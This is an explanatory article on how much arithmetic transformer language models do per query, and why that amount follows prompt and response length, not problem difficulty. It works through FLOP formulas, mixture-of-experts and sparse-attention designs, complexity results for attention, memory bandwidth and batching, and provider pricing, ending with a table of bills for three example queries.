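# How inference compute in language models scales with prompt and response length, and why it does not track problem difficulty

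## What work does a language model do when it answers a query?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in text and continues it one small piece at a time. Training fixes the numbers inside the model. After that, the model does new arithmetic for every question a user sends. Engineers call this step inference, and the amount of arithmetic in it is the inference compute. In models that use the transformer design, as most current ones do, each piece of text takes almost the same amount of arithmetic whatever the question, so the total depends on how much text the model reads and writes. The difficulty of a question raises the total only if it leads the model to write more.

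Suppose a user asks gpt-oss-120b, "Is 341550071728320 a prime number? Answer yes or no." The answer is no, because the number ends in zero. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the model's design in detail. Stronger models exist, but the developers of the strongest ones do not publish their designs.

### From text to tokens

Before the model runs, a separate program called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens, the units that the model reads and writes. A token is a word or part of a word, or sometimes a single character or punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of about four characters, or three quarters of a word, per token. The tokenizer usually keeps a common word as one token and splits rarer strings into several. For example, the tokenizer for OpenAI's GPT-4o splits "BentoML" into "B", "ento"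 and "ML", according to BentoML's *How does LLM inference work*.

Each token has an ID number in a fixed vocabulary, which has 201,088 entries for gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's tokenizers cut long numbers into groups of up to three digits, so the fifteen-digit number takes five tokens and the whole query takes about sixteen. The chat software adds a few more tokens to mark who wrote the message and where it ends.

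### Through the layers

The model replaces each token ID with a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In gpt-oss-120b, each list has 2,880 numbers and there are 36 layers. Each layer starts with an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens. For each token, the layer computes three shorter sets of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens before it and adds up their values, giving most weight to the best matches. The list for "prime" can then reflect which number the question is about. A feed-forward step then transforms each token's list separately.

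After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list of numbers to score every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, ending in this prediction.

Most of the arithmetic in a forward pass consists of multiplying these lists by the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers set during training. gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion of them, called the active parameters, to process any one token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so each feed-forward step has 128 alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks four of them for each token. Different tokens may go to different experts, but the router always picks four, regardless of how easy or hard the token is.

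This work is measured in FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single floating-point addition or multiplication. *CWM* (2025), a technical report on a model for writing code, counts one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token the weight processes. By that count, gpt-oss-120b uses roughly ten billion FLOPs per token, excluding the comparisons between tokens that attention requires.

### Prefill and decode

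Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model processes all the prompt tokens in parallel. It does not need to predict these tokens, but attention for every later token requires their keys and values at every layer, as *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) explains. The serving software stores the keys and values in memory called the KV cache, so that the model does not have to compute them again. For each token, every layer of gpt-oss-120b produces eight keys and eight values of 64 numbers each, for a total of about 37,000 stored numbers across its 36 layers.

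Processing tokens in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic. A forward pass over sixteen tokens takes about sixteen times as many FLOPs as a pass over one.

Prefill ends with a set of probabilities for the first token of the reply. The software picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by the probabilities. Suppose it picks "No". The model then begins decode, the phase in which it writes output tokens one after another. It passes "No" through all 36 layers, and in each one it compares the token's query with the cached keys and adds the token's own key and value to the cache. It then produces probabilities for the next token. Outside attention, a token takes the same number of operations in decode as in prefill, according to the accounting in *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025). The number of attention operations grows with the context length, the number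 of tokens the model can look back on at that point.

Decode continues until the model produces a special end-of-sequence token (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025, *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems*). A length limit can also stop it. In the example, the end-of-sequence token probably comes right after "No" and ends the reply. This token is in the vocabulary like any other and has its own probability at every step, so no part of the system calculates in advance how long a reply should be. OpenAI warns developers on its help page that the size of an input does not predict the size of the output.

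Processing the prompt often takes more compute than generating the response, because each token requires nearly the same amount of arithmetic and the prompt is often much longer. Agrawal and colleagues report that in 2024 traffic from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, coding requests had a median prompt of 1,928 tokens and a median output of 8. For conversation, the medians were 928 and 41.

### Reasoning tokens and answer tokens

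Reasoning models can reverse that balance. Developers train these models, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that turn out well), to write out their working before they answer. Their output consists of reasoning tokens, which contain the working, and answer tokens, which make up the reply. gpt-oss-120b is a reasoning model. Its chat format puts the working in a channel called "analysis" and the reply in one called "final", and with its ordinary settings it would probably write some working even for the example query.

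Many services hide the reasoning but still charge for it. A sample usage record in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, lists 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning, so the reader saw at most 162 tokens of output. A reasoning token passes through the same layers as an answer token. The hidden reasoning therefore accounted for about four fifths of all the tokens processed and roughly four fifths of the arithmetic. The guide gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per response, so even a one-word answer can take a great deal of compute.

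Price and waiting time are poor measures of that compute. Doubleword's *GPT OSS 120B*, a vendor's page for the same model, lists a million output tokens at $0.60 for immediate service and $0.30 for a wait of up to 24 hours. The same model does the same arithmetic per token at both prices. Agrawal and colleagues divide waiting time into queueing, prefill and decode, and the time spent queueing depends on how many other people are using the service.

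### What "difficult" can mean

Whether compute follows difficulty depends on what one means by difficulty. Four measures are common, and all of them have drawbacks.

The most intuitive measure of difficulty is how long a person with a stated level of skill takes to solve a problem. It allows comparison across subjects as different as law and geometry, but different problems are hard for people and for models. For example, a model may recall an obscure date or sort a long list in one go, while a person would need a while to do either.

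One can instead count the steps that a known algorithm takes, but the count depends on the algorithm. For example, 341550071728321, the number in the example query plus one, has no prime factor below ten million. Checking whether it is prime by dividing by each prime in turn therefore takes more than 660,000 divisions to find a factor, whereas a modern primality test needs a few hundred multiplications. In *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoid having to choose an algorithm by defining a question's complexity as the length of its shortest valid solution on a fixed Turing machine, an idealised computer. The definition is exact, but the minimum length is generally infeasible to compute, so for their experiments they built questions whose order of complexity they knew, for instance by asking for the same matrix update once, twice and so on up to thirty times.

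The failure rate is the share of attempts at a problem that a given model gets wrong. It is popular because it is easy to measure, but it depends on the model as much as on the problem, so a problem that was hard by this measure last year may be easy for a current model.

A model's minimum reasoning length is the fewest reasoning tokens with which it still answers correctly at a stated rate. This measure is the most closely related to compute, but finding it requires running the model many times at many different lengths, and the result holds only for that model.

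These measures can disagree about which of two problems is harder. Zhang and colleagues gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 a squaring question by itself, and then a longer question that asked for a sum first and the squaring afterwards. The longer question is harder when measured by steps, since it includes the squaring, but the model got it right 50% of the time, compared with 38% for the squaring alone. The model also wrote fewer reasoning tokens for the longer question, 817 against 1,197, though these counts don't show how many tokens it needed. Zhang and colleagues picked this pair by hand as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the measures disagree. The accuracy gap is also small. If the model had eight attempts at each question, as in the paper's main tests, the gap would be a single correct answer.

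### How difficulty enters the total

The claim about compute and difficulty has two parts, and they rest on different kinds of evidence.

The model's design makes compute per token almost independent of difficulty. Changing the last digit of the example query gives "Is 341550071728321 a prime number? Answer yes or no." The answer is again no, because the number is 10,670,053 times 32,010,157, but nobody sees that at a glance, and trial division with pencil and paper would take years. Both queries have the same number of tokens, so prefill sends the same number through the same 36 layers, with four experts per token in each layer, and each token has the same number of earlier tokens to attend to. If the model answers both queries with the single token "No" and writes no reasoning, decode is also the same, and the number of FLOPs is identical. The values inside the model differ, and the router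 may choose other experts, but neither affects the count.

A correct "No" would not prove that the model had done the factoring, either. Only about one number in 33 of that size is prime, so "No" is a good guess. Theorists have proved, under certain assumptions, that a fixed stack of layers cannot carry out some computations in one pass, and the model does not gain layers when a problem is harder.

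The computation a token needs, by contrast, varies a great deal. Du, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Token Cost?*, took correct answers written by a model with 72 billion parameters and found, for each token, the smallest model that would have predicted it from the same preceding text. On two sets of mathematics problems and one of programming problems, a model of the same family with half a billion parameters matched 92 to 95% of the tokens. The large model had run its full computation for all of them. However, the small model was given the correct preceding text at every step. When it had to write whole answers from the prompt, its accuracy was 54 percentage points below that of the large model, so the few tokens it misses evidently matter a lot.

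The number of output tokens depends only partly on difficulty, and only experiments can show how much. A model allowed to reason may write three lines about the number that ends in 0 and thousands of tokens about the one that ends in 1. Total compute would then differ enormously, while compute per token would barely change. OpenAI's guide describes its models as working this way, using fewer tokens for simpler tasks. But nothing in the architecture ties length to difficulty. The model writes until it produces a stop token, and it learned in training when to produce one. Length can therefore fail to track difficulty, as it did when DeepSeek-R1 wrote more reasoning for the shorter task. In wider tests by Zhang and colleagues, most reasoning models did write more as the number of steps grew, but when two independent questions were combined, the length of the reasoning did not match the total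 for the two questions asked separately.

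## How many operations do a prompt and a response take?

The arithmetic in a query depends on five numbers. Three of them describe the model: N, its active parameters; L, its number of layers; and d, its width, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The other two are P, the number of prompt tokens, and R, the number of output tokens, including any reasoning. For a standard transformer the total is about

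**2N(P + R) + 2Ld(P + R)² FLOPs.**

The first term counts multiplications by the model's weights, and the second counts the operations in attention. Only P and R change from one query to the next.

### Two FLOPs per weight

Each weight in a matrix requires one multiplication and one addition per token. For example, a matrix that turns a list of three numbers into a list of two has six weights. Each of the two results is a sum of three products, so the step takes six multiplications and, if each sum starts from zero, six additions. The same holds for a matrix of any size, so a model with N active parameters uses about 2N FLOPs per token. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) uses the same figure and ignores attention when the context is short.

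The better-known figure of 6N applies to training. For each multiplication in the forward pass, training needs two more of the same size to work out how to change the weights, as *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* in How To Scale Your Model shows. Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes a third as many operations, or 2N.

The 2N count is slightly off at both ends of the model. At the input, the software looks up each token's list in a table without multiplying, so the table's weights don't add to the count. At the output, the model multiplies by a large matrix to score every token in the vocabulary. In gpt-oss-120b, this matrix has 201,088 × 2,880 weights, or 579 million, which is more than a tenth of the active parameters. During prefill, the software needs these scores only for the last prompt token, so it can skip the matrix for the others. The remaining operations,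 such as rescaling the lists between steps, are few enough to ignore.

### What attention adds

N includes the matrices that produce queries, keys and values. It does not include the comparisons between tokens, because these multiply one token's numbers by another's and involve no weights.

Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model from Meta, is a convenient example because it is dense, meaning that every token uses all the weights, and it uses standard attention in every layer. It has L = 80 layers and a width of d = 8,192. Each layer splits a token's query among 64 attention heads, which each handle 128 numbers. Comparing the query with one key takes d multiplications and d additions across all the heads, or 2d FLOPs. Multiplying the matching value by its attention weight and adding it to the running sum takes another 2d. Each token in the context therefore adds 4d FLOPs per layer, so for a token with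 S tokens in its context, these steps take 4LdS FLOPs across the whole model.

Several heads in this model share the same keys and values. This shrinks the KV cache but saves no arithmetic here, because each head still makes its own comparisons.

The total for a query is proportional to the sum of its tokens' context lengths. The first token attends only to itself, the second to two tokens, and so on up to the last, which attends to T = P + R tokens. These lengths add up to T(T + 1)/2, which is close to T²/2 unless the text is very short. Multiplying by 4Ld gives 2LdT², the second term of the formula.

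The factor of one half comes from the causal mask, the rule that a token may attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Some published counts include the full T-by-T grid of comparisons, which doubles the attention term. *How To Scale Your Model* and the article *How fast can an LLM go?* both count this way. For the prefill of a 1,024-token prompt on a model of this size, the article gives 1.42 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs for the weights and 2.75 × 10¹² for attention. Applying the mask would halve the attention figure, which would lower the total by only about 1%. At 100,000 tokens, though, ignoring the mask raises the total by almost half. The right count depends on the software. Some programs compute the whole grid and discard half of it, while better ones skip most of the masked half.

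The formula also assumes that the model keeps its KV cache. Without the cache, the model would reprocess the entire text for every new token, and a 1,000-token prompt with a 10,000-token response would take roughly 5,000 times as much arithmetic.

The cache also saves computation between messages. If C tokens are already in the cache and the model reads or writes n more, the new tokens take 2Nn + 4LdCn + 2Ldn² FLOPs. Suppose a user has asked Llama 3 70B about a 100,000-token document and sends a follow-up that adds 30 tokens, question and answer together. With the cache still in place, the follow-up takes about 1.2 × 10¹³ FLOPs. If the service has deleted the cache, the model must read the document again, and the follow-up takes more than 2,000 times as many FLOPs.

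### Three queries

The table applies the formula to three queries, with N = 70 billion, L = 80 and d = 8,192.

| Prompt tokens | Output tokens | FLOPs for weights | FLOPs for attention | Total | Attention share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.41 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 × 10¹² | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.54 × 10¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 9% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 1.40 × 10¹⁶ | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ | 48% |

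The first two queries could be the same question, answered once directly and once after long reasoning. With the reasoning, the query takes about twelve times as many operations, and nearly all of the extra operations are the 2N per token.

The third prompt is about as long as a novel. If the user asks for the name of a character's dog, and the name appears on every other page, the question is easy. Answering it still takes sixteen times as much compute as generating 10,000 tokens of reasoning about a hard problem with a short statement.

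This formula gives the same total when the prompt and response lengths are swapped, so a 10,000-token prompt with a 1,000-token response takes as many FLOPs as the second query. The time and price can differ greatly, mainly because the hardware must fetch the weights from memory again for each round of output tokens.

The third query has 99 times as many tokens as the first but takes 190 times as many FLOPs. The extra factor comes from attention. An output token takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOPs at the end of the short prompt and 4.0 × 10¹¹, nearly three times as many, at the end of the long one. Compute per token in a standard transformer is therefore only roughly constant and varies with the token's position in the text.

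### When attention matches the rest

How To Scale Your Model gives a rule of thumb for the context length S at which attention takes as many FLOPs as everything else. It assumes that each layer has three feed-forward matrices with 4d² weights each and four attention matrices with d² weights each, where d is the model's width. That makes 16d² weights per layer and 16Ld² across L layers, so multiplying by the weights takes 32Ld² FLOPs per token. Attention takes another 4LdS. The two are equal when S = 8d, which is about 65,000 tokens for a width of 8,192.

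Llama 3 70B reaches that point somewhat earlier, at about 53,000 tokens, because it has 70 billion parameters instead of the 86 billion the rule gives. Its key and value matrices are smaller than the rule assumes, and its feed-forward step is narrower.

This crossover applies to a single token with S tokens behind it. Over a whole text, the average token has half of the text behind it, so the two terms of the formula become equal when the text is twice as long, about 107,000 tokens. The third query is slightly shorter than that, so attention's share is 48%. Counts that ignore the mask also put the crossover for a whole text at 8d. Most chat messages have at most a few thousand tokens, so attention adds a few percent and 2N per token is a good enough estimate.

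### Mixture-of-experts and a cheaper prefill

Almost all large models have moved to mixture-of-experts designs since Llama 3, according to *How fast can an LLM go?*. The newest ones have also changed how attention works. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' designs, has changed them more than most. Its DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active per token, and the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion, of which 13 billion are active, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

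A later model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, saves computation by using only a small share of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes 40 layers, each with one shared expert that every token uses and 384 others from which a router picks six. Each expert has three matrices of 5,120 × 2,304 weights, or 35 million weights in total. The experts hold about 545 billion of the model's 552 billion main parameters, but the seven used per layer hold only 10 billion across all 40 layers. Attention and the other parts bring the active parameters to 16 billion, so an output token takes about 3.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs, excluding the work of attending to earlier tokens. A dense model with 552 billion parameters would need 34 times as many.

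DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also has 196 billion parameters in lookup tables. For each token, the software uses the last two to four tokens to look up a few entries. These parameters take up memory but require almost no arithmetic, so a model's total size is an even worse measure of its compute than it used to be.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses only 8 billion parameters for a prompt token. Prefill has to supply only keys and values for most of the prompt, not predictions, and DeepSeek's engineers took advantage of this by dividing the model into an encoder, the lower 20 layers, and a decoder, the upper 20. In an ordinary transformer, each upper layer computes keys and values from the output of the layer just below it, so every prompt token must pass through the whole stack. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the upper layers compute their long-range keys and values directly from the output of layer 20, so most prompt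 tokens can stop there.

The exception is the last 128 prompt tokens, which the model runs through the upper half too. It does this because each layer also attends to the most recent 128 tokens through a separate short-range channel, and the upper layers compute the keys and values for that channel in the usual way. An exact result would require thousands of tokens, but the engineers found that this approximation had a negligible effect on response quality.

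The first term of the formula then becomes 2N₁P + 2N₂R, with N₁ = 8 billion and N₂ = 16 billion. In this term, an output token takes twice as many operations as a prompt token. The difference depends only on whether a token is in the prompt or the response, so an easy prompt still takes as many operations as a hard one if the prompt and response lengths are the same.

### Compressed and sparse attention

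DeepSeek reduced the attention term in two ways. The first is compression, which merges the keys and values of neighbouring tokens into a single entry. This entry is a weighted average, with weights the model computes from the tokens themselves. Merging tokens in pairs halves the number of entries to compare with. The second is sparse attention, in which each token attends to only a small selection of entries. A component called the indexer selects them by giving every entry a rough score, using its own queries and keys, which are much smaller than those of the main attention. Only the entries with the highest scores go through the full attention calculation.

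DeepSeek-V4 alternates between two kinds of attention layer. One merges short runs of tokens and attends to only some of the resulting entries, while the other merges much longer runs and attends to all of them. With a million tokens of context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% as many FLOPs per token as its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash needs 10%. V3.2 already used sparse attention, so the saving over standard attention is larger.

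In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a token attends to at most 512 selected entries and 128 recent tokens in each layer, however long the text is. Based on the published dimensions, this takes about 3.2 billion FLOPs per output token, a tenth of what the weights take. Only the indexer's work grows with the context, and only eight of the 40 layers run an indexer. The others reuse the most recent selection. Four of those eight search only a shortlist of up to 16,384 entries produced by an earlier layer. The other four scan the whole context, three of them in compressed form. Each additional token of context adds about 20,000 FLOPs per output token, compared with 2.6 million in Llama 3 70B.

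As a result, the FLOPs per output token rise by only a quarter when the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. That figure depends on an unusual way of counting. Chips can multiply numbers faster if they store them with fewer bits, so DeepSeek counts an operation on 16-bit numbers as one, on 8-bit numbers as a half and on 4-bit numbers as a quarter. The indexer works with 4-bit numbers, so each operation it adds counts as only a quarter. If every operation counts as one, as in the rest of this section, the published dimensions imply a rise from about 35 billion to 57 billion FLOPs, or roughly 60%. Both increases are far smaller than with standard attention. If Llama 3 70B could take a million tokens, its FLOPs per output token would rise nineteenfold over the same range.

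Here are the three queries again, with rough totals for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash that count every operation as one.

| Prompt tokens | Output tokens | Llama 3 70B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 2.0 × 10¹³ | 7 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 3.7 × 10¹⁴ | 5 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 15 |

Attention, including the indexer, now accounts for between about 6% and 12% of the operations. The long document takes five times as many operations as the long stretch of reasoning, down from sixteen times as many. The three queries rank in the same order, but output length matters more than before. The total also depends on how the tokens are divided between prompt and response. A prompt of 10,000 tokens with a response of 1,000 takes about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, a little over half the total for the second query.

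These totals leave out the extra work of guessing tokens in advance and checking the guesses. DeepSeek pairs the model with a small drafting module that guesses up to five tokens ahead, and the main model checks several guesses at once. This speeds up generation, but whenever the main model rejects a guess, the operations used to check it produce no output.

### Must attention grow with the square?

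Even in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a few layers score every entry for every token, so the total number of operations still includes a term proportional to the square of the length. For the prompt, that term's coefficient is about 200 times smaller than in Llama 3 70B. The widely used FlashAttention saves memory by computing the grid of comparisons in small blocks, but the number of operations remains quadratic.

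Until October 2026, theorists had a strong argument that no algorithm could do fundamentally better on every input. In *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention*, Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022) proved that computing attention takes time quadratic in the length of the input, unless the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is false. This conjecture concerns k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most k variables. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. If SETH is true, no algorithm can do much better for large k. Specifically, for any ε above zero, there is some k for which 2^((1−ε)n) steps are not enough.

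The orthogonal vectors problem connects k-SAT to attention. Given two sets of n lists of zeros and ones, the problem is to decide whether there is a pair, one list from each set, that never has a one in the same position. The obvious method checks all n² pairs. In 2005 Ryan Williams showed that a much faster method would also speed up k-SAT. He split the variables into two halves and made a list for each way of setting each half. Each list has one position per condition, with a zero if that setting already satisfies the condition and a one if it doesn't. If a list from one half and a list from the other never have a one in the same position, their two settings together satisfy every condition.

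Duman Keles and colleagues turned a problem of this kind into an attention calculation. In the simplest version of their proof, they first convert the orthogonal vectors problem into a search for two lists, one from each of two sets, that share at least t ones. They use one set as queries and the other as keys, and multiply the keys by 2 log n. Attention raises e to the power of each query-key score, which here is 2 log n times the number of shared ones. A single key that shares t ones with a query therefore contributes more than n keys that each share t − 1. As a result, the output for a query shows whether any key shares at least t ones with it. An algorithm that computed attention in much less than n² time would find such pairs equally fast, and SETH would then be false.

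Other researchers extended the argument to approximate attention. Alman and Song showed in 2023 that an algorithm can approximate attention very accurately in nearly linear time when the entries of the queries and keys are small enough. For entries past a certain size, SETH rules out that accuracy in much less than quadratic time. Their result left open whether a fast algorithm could achieve a modest error. When the values are between 0 and 1, answering 1/2 everywhere is never off by more than 1/2. In September 2026, Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues proved in *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* that, under SETH, no truly subquadratic algorithm can guarantee a smaller error on all inputs. They also showed that during decode, even software that prepares the KV cache in advance cannot reliably find the few keys that receive most of the attention without spending time nearly proportional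 to the context length on each token. DeepSeek's indexer, which scans the whole context, is consistent with that limit.

Two algorithms disproved SETH a month later. OpenAI published one that solves k-SAT, for every fixed k, in a number of steps whose exponent grows more slowly than n, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented another. Both came with computer-checked proofs. The theorems about attention are still valid as statements about what would follow if SETH were true, but since SETH is false, they no longer give any reason to believe that attention needs quadratic time.

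They give no reason to believe the opposite, either. Fortnow made the general point in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that results derived from SETH may still be true. Fast attention would give a fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors, which would give one for k-SAT, but the argument doesn't show that a fast algorithm for k-SAT would give one for either of the other problems. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, notes that the orthogonal vectors conjecture, which says that no algorithm is much faster than checking all pairs, is still open. He also proves a version of it outright for circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates. Ordinary computers don't have that restriction, so his proof is only partial support.

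The proof by Duman Keles and colleagues starts from the orthogonal vectors problem, so it still works if one assumes the orthogonal vectors conjecture instead of SETH. The other two proofs start from the problem of finding the closest pair among two sets of lists, whose difficulty had also been derived from SETH. They now hold only if that difficulty can be derived from a different assumption.

None of this changes how much computation a query takes today. The theorems concern guarantees for every possible input, including inputs designed to be as difficult as possible, while sparse attention only has to work on the texts that people actually send. The new k-SAT algorithm also doesn't offer a practical shortcut. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that even the fastest version of OpenAI's method begins to differ from trying every possibility only for inputs with at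 least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

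## Why does an output token cost more than a prompt token, and what does that do to the bill?

An output token takes about as much arithmetic as a prompt token, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all charge five times as much for it on their leading models. The main reason is that a chip has to fetch each weight from memory before it can multiply by it, and fetching takes much longer than multiplying. The chip can fetch each weight once for a whole prompt, but it has to fetch it again for every output token.

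### Arithmetic intensity

The speed of a chip running a language model is limited by how many FLOPs it can perform per second and by its memory bandwidth, which is how many bytes it can move from memory per second. *How to Scale Your Model* warns that a chip rated at 500 trillion operations per second can easily reach only a tenth of that rate if it is busy moving parameters around.

The arithmetic intensity of the work, which is the number of FLOPs the chip performs for each byte it moves, determines which limit applies. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, can perform about 989 trillion FLOPs per second on 16-bit numbers and move about 3.35 trillion bytes per second. It therefore needs to perform about 295 FLOPs per byte to keep its arithmetic units fully in use. Below that, they are idle part of the time.

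A 16-bit weight is two bytes, and processing a token takes two FLOPs per weight. When a server writes a reply for a single user, it fetches every weight for each token, so the arithmetic intensity is 1 FLOP per byte. In prefill, the server fetches each weight once and uses it for every token in the prompt, so the intensity for a 1,000-token prompt is 1,000.

Suppose a server with eight H100s runs Llama 3 70B, whose weights are 140 billion bytes. Together the chips need 5.2 milliseconds to fetch the weights but only 0.018 milliseconds to do one token's arithmetic. Prefill for a 1,000-token prompt takes about 18 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent on arithmetic. Generating 1,000 tokens one after another takes 5.2 seconds, almost 300 times as long for practically the same number of FLOPs, because the chips fetch the weights again for each token. These best-case times ignore delays when the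 chips exchange results.

### Batching

Decoding for one user at a time would leave the chips idle more than 99% of the time, which no provider could afford. Servers therefore use batching, running the next decode step for many users at once. In each step, the server fetches each weight once and uses it for one token from each user's text.

Erdil gives a formula for the time of one decode step in a dense model with short contexts. With b requests in the batch, the step takes

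**max(wN / M, 2Nb / F) seconds,**

where N is the number of weights, w the bytes per weight, M the memory bandwidth and F the chip's FLOPs per second. The first quantity is the time to fetch the weights and the second is the time for the arithmetic. The longer of the two sets the pace, because a chip can fetch and multiply at the same time. Until the two are equal, at b = wF/2M, the server can add requests without slowing down anyone's reply. For 16-bit weights on an H100, that happens at about 295 requests.

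Mixture-of-experts models need much bigger batches than dense models to reuse their weights as often. In each layer, gpt-oss-120b sends each token to four of 128 experts, so the average expert processes one token in 32, and the batch has to be 32 times as large. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which picks six experts out of 384, the factor is 64. A provider with a lot of traffic can fill such batches, but someone running the model alone cannot.

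### Every text has its own KV cache

Batching lets the server fetch the weights once for all users in a batch, but the server must still fetch a separate KV cache for each user, because each user's text has its own keys and values. With standard attention, the server must fetch a text's entire cache for every token it adds to that text.

Llama 3 70B stores 163,840 numbers for each token in the context, or about 328,000 bytes at 16 bits each. Attending to that token takes 2.6 million FLOPs. The arithmetic intensity is therefore 8 FLOPs per byte, far below the 295 required to use the chip's full computing speed, and it stays at 8 however many users are in the batch. Prefill doesn't have this problem, because many prompt tokens can use the same keys and values after a single fetch.

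Here are the best-case times for one decode step on the same eight-chip server.

| Users in the batch | Context per user | Weights fetched | KV cache fetched | Fetching time | Arithmetic time | Time per output token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 tokens | 140 GB | 0.3 GB | 5.2 ms | 0.02 ms | 5.2 ms |
| 100 | 1,000 tokens | 140 GB | 33 GB | 6.4 ms | 1.8 ms | 0.06 ms |
| 100 | 10,000 tokens | 140 GB | 328 GB | 17.5 ms | 2.1 ms | 0.17 ms |

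Prefill takes 0.018 to 0.019 milliseconds per token at these lengths, so with 100 users, an output token takes up the server for about 3.6 times as long as a prompt token when contexts are short, and about nine times as long when they reach 10,000 tokens. A larger batch would not help much with the long contexts, because fetching 10,000 tokens of KV cache takes 0.12 milliseconds per output token at any batch size, and the server's 640 GB of memory has room for the weights and only about 150 users with contexts that long.

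Measurements from a real service show a similar gap. *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (2025) reports 24-hour averages for servers with eight H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for China. Each server handled about 73,700 prompt tokens per second in prefill or wrote about 14,800 output tokens per second in decode, a ratio of five. But 56% of the prompt tokens were already cached from earlier requests, so the servers computed only about 32,000 per second, a little over twice the decode rate. DeepSeek's models also compress the KV cache heavily, which makes their decode cheaper than that of a model like Llama 3 70B.

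### What providers charge

Providers set prices commercially and don't publish their margins, but the price lists follow the same pattern as the hardware. These are standard prices in dollars per million tokens at the start of December 2026, from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*.

| Model | Prompt | Cached prompt | Output, including reasoning |
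|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 |

The cached price applies under prompt caching, when a request begins with the same text as a recent one and the provider has kept the KV cache for that text. A cached token costs a twentieth of the normal price at OpenAI and Google, and a fortieth for Claude Fable 5.2. Storing text in the cache can cost extra. OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens to keep GPT-6.2 Astra's cache for 30 minutes, and Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a rate of 1.25 times the prompt price for five minutes or twice that price for an hour. At Anthropic's rates, the five-minute cache saves more than it costs the first time the user sends the text again.

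Long prompts sometimes carry a surcharge. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, a prompt of more than 200,000 tokens raises the prompt price from $2 to $4 per million tokens and the output price from $12 to $18. The higher rates apply to every token in the request, so going from 200,000 to 201,000 prompt tokens raises the cost of the prompt from $0.40 to about $0.80. In October 2026, OpenAI's long-context prices for GPT-6 Astra were $20 instead of $10 for prompt tokens and $75 instead of $50 for output. The threshold was 272,000 prompt tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

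These surcharges are becoming less common. Google lists a single rate for each Gemini 4 model, and OpenAI's newer price list has no long-context rates. In 2025, Anthropic doubled the prompt price of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 above 200,000 tokens, but its models since Claude 4.6 cost the same per token at 900,000 tokens as at 9,000. Compressed and sparse attention would explain the change, since they cut the arithmetic and the fetching that a long context requires. The three companies don't publish their designs, though, and competition may explain it just as well.

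Speed also affects the price. A provider can generate tokens faster by splitting a model across more chips, so that each chip fetches fewer weights, but the chips then spend more time waiting for each other. In Erdil's simplified model for short contexts, the fastest arrangement uses about three times as much chip time per token as the most efficient one. Anthropic charges double for a mode that writes up to 2.5 times as fast. OpenAI's Ultrafast mode costs three times the standard rate, rising to six times in March 2027.

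### A plain answer and a reasoned answer

At GPT-6.2 Astra's rates, these are the bills for the three queries from the compute tables, with no caching.

| Query | Prompt tokens | Output tokens | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 1,000 | 10 | $0.0084 |
| Reasoned answer | 1,000 | 10,000 | $0.41 |
| Short answer about a long document | 100,000 | 10 | $0.80 |

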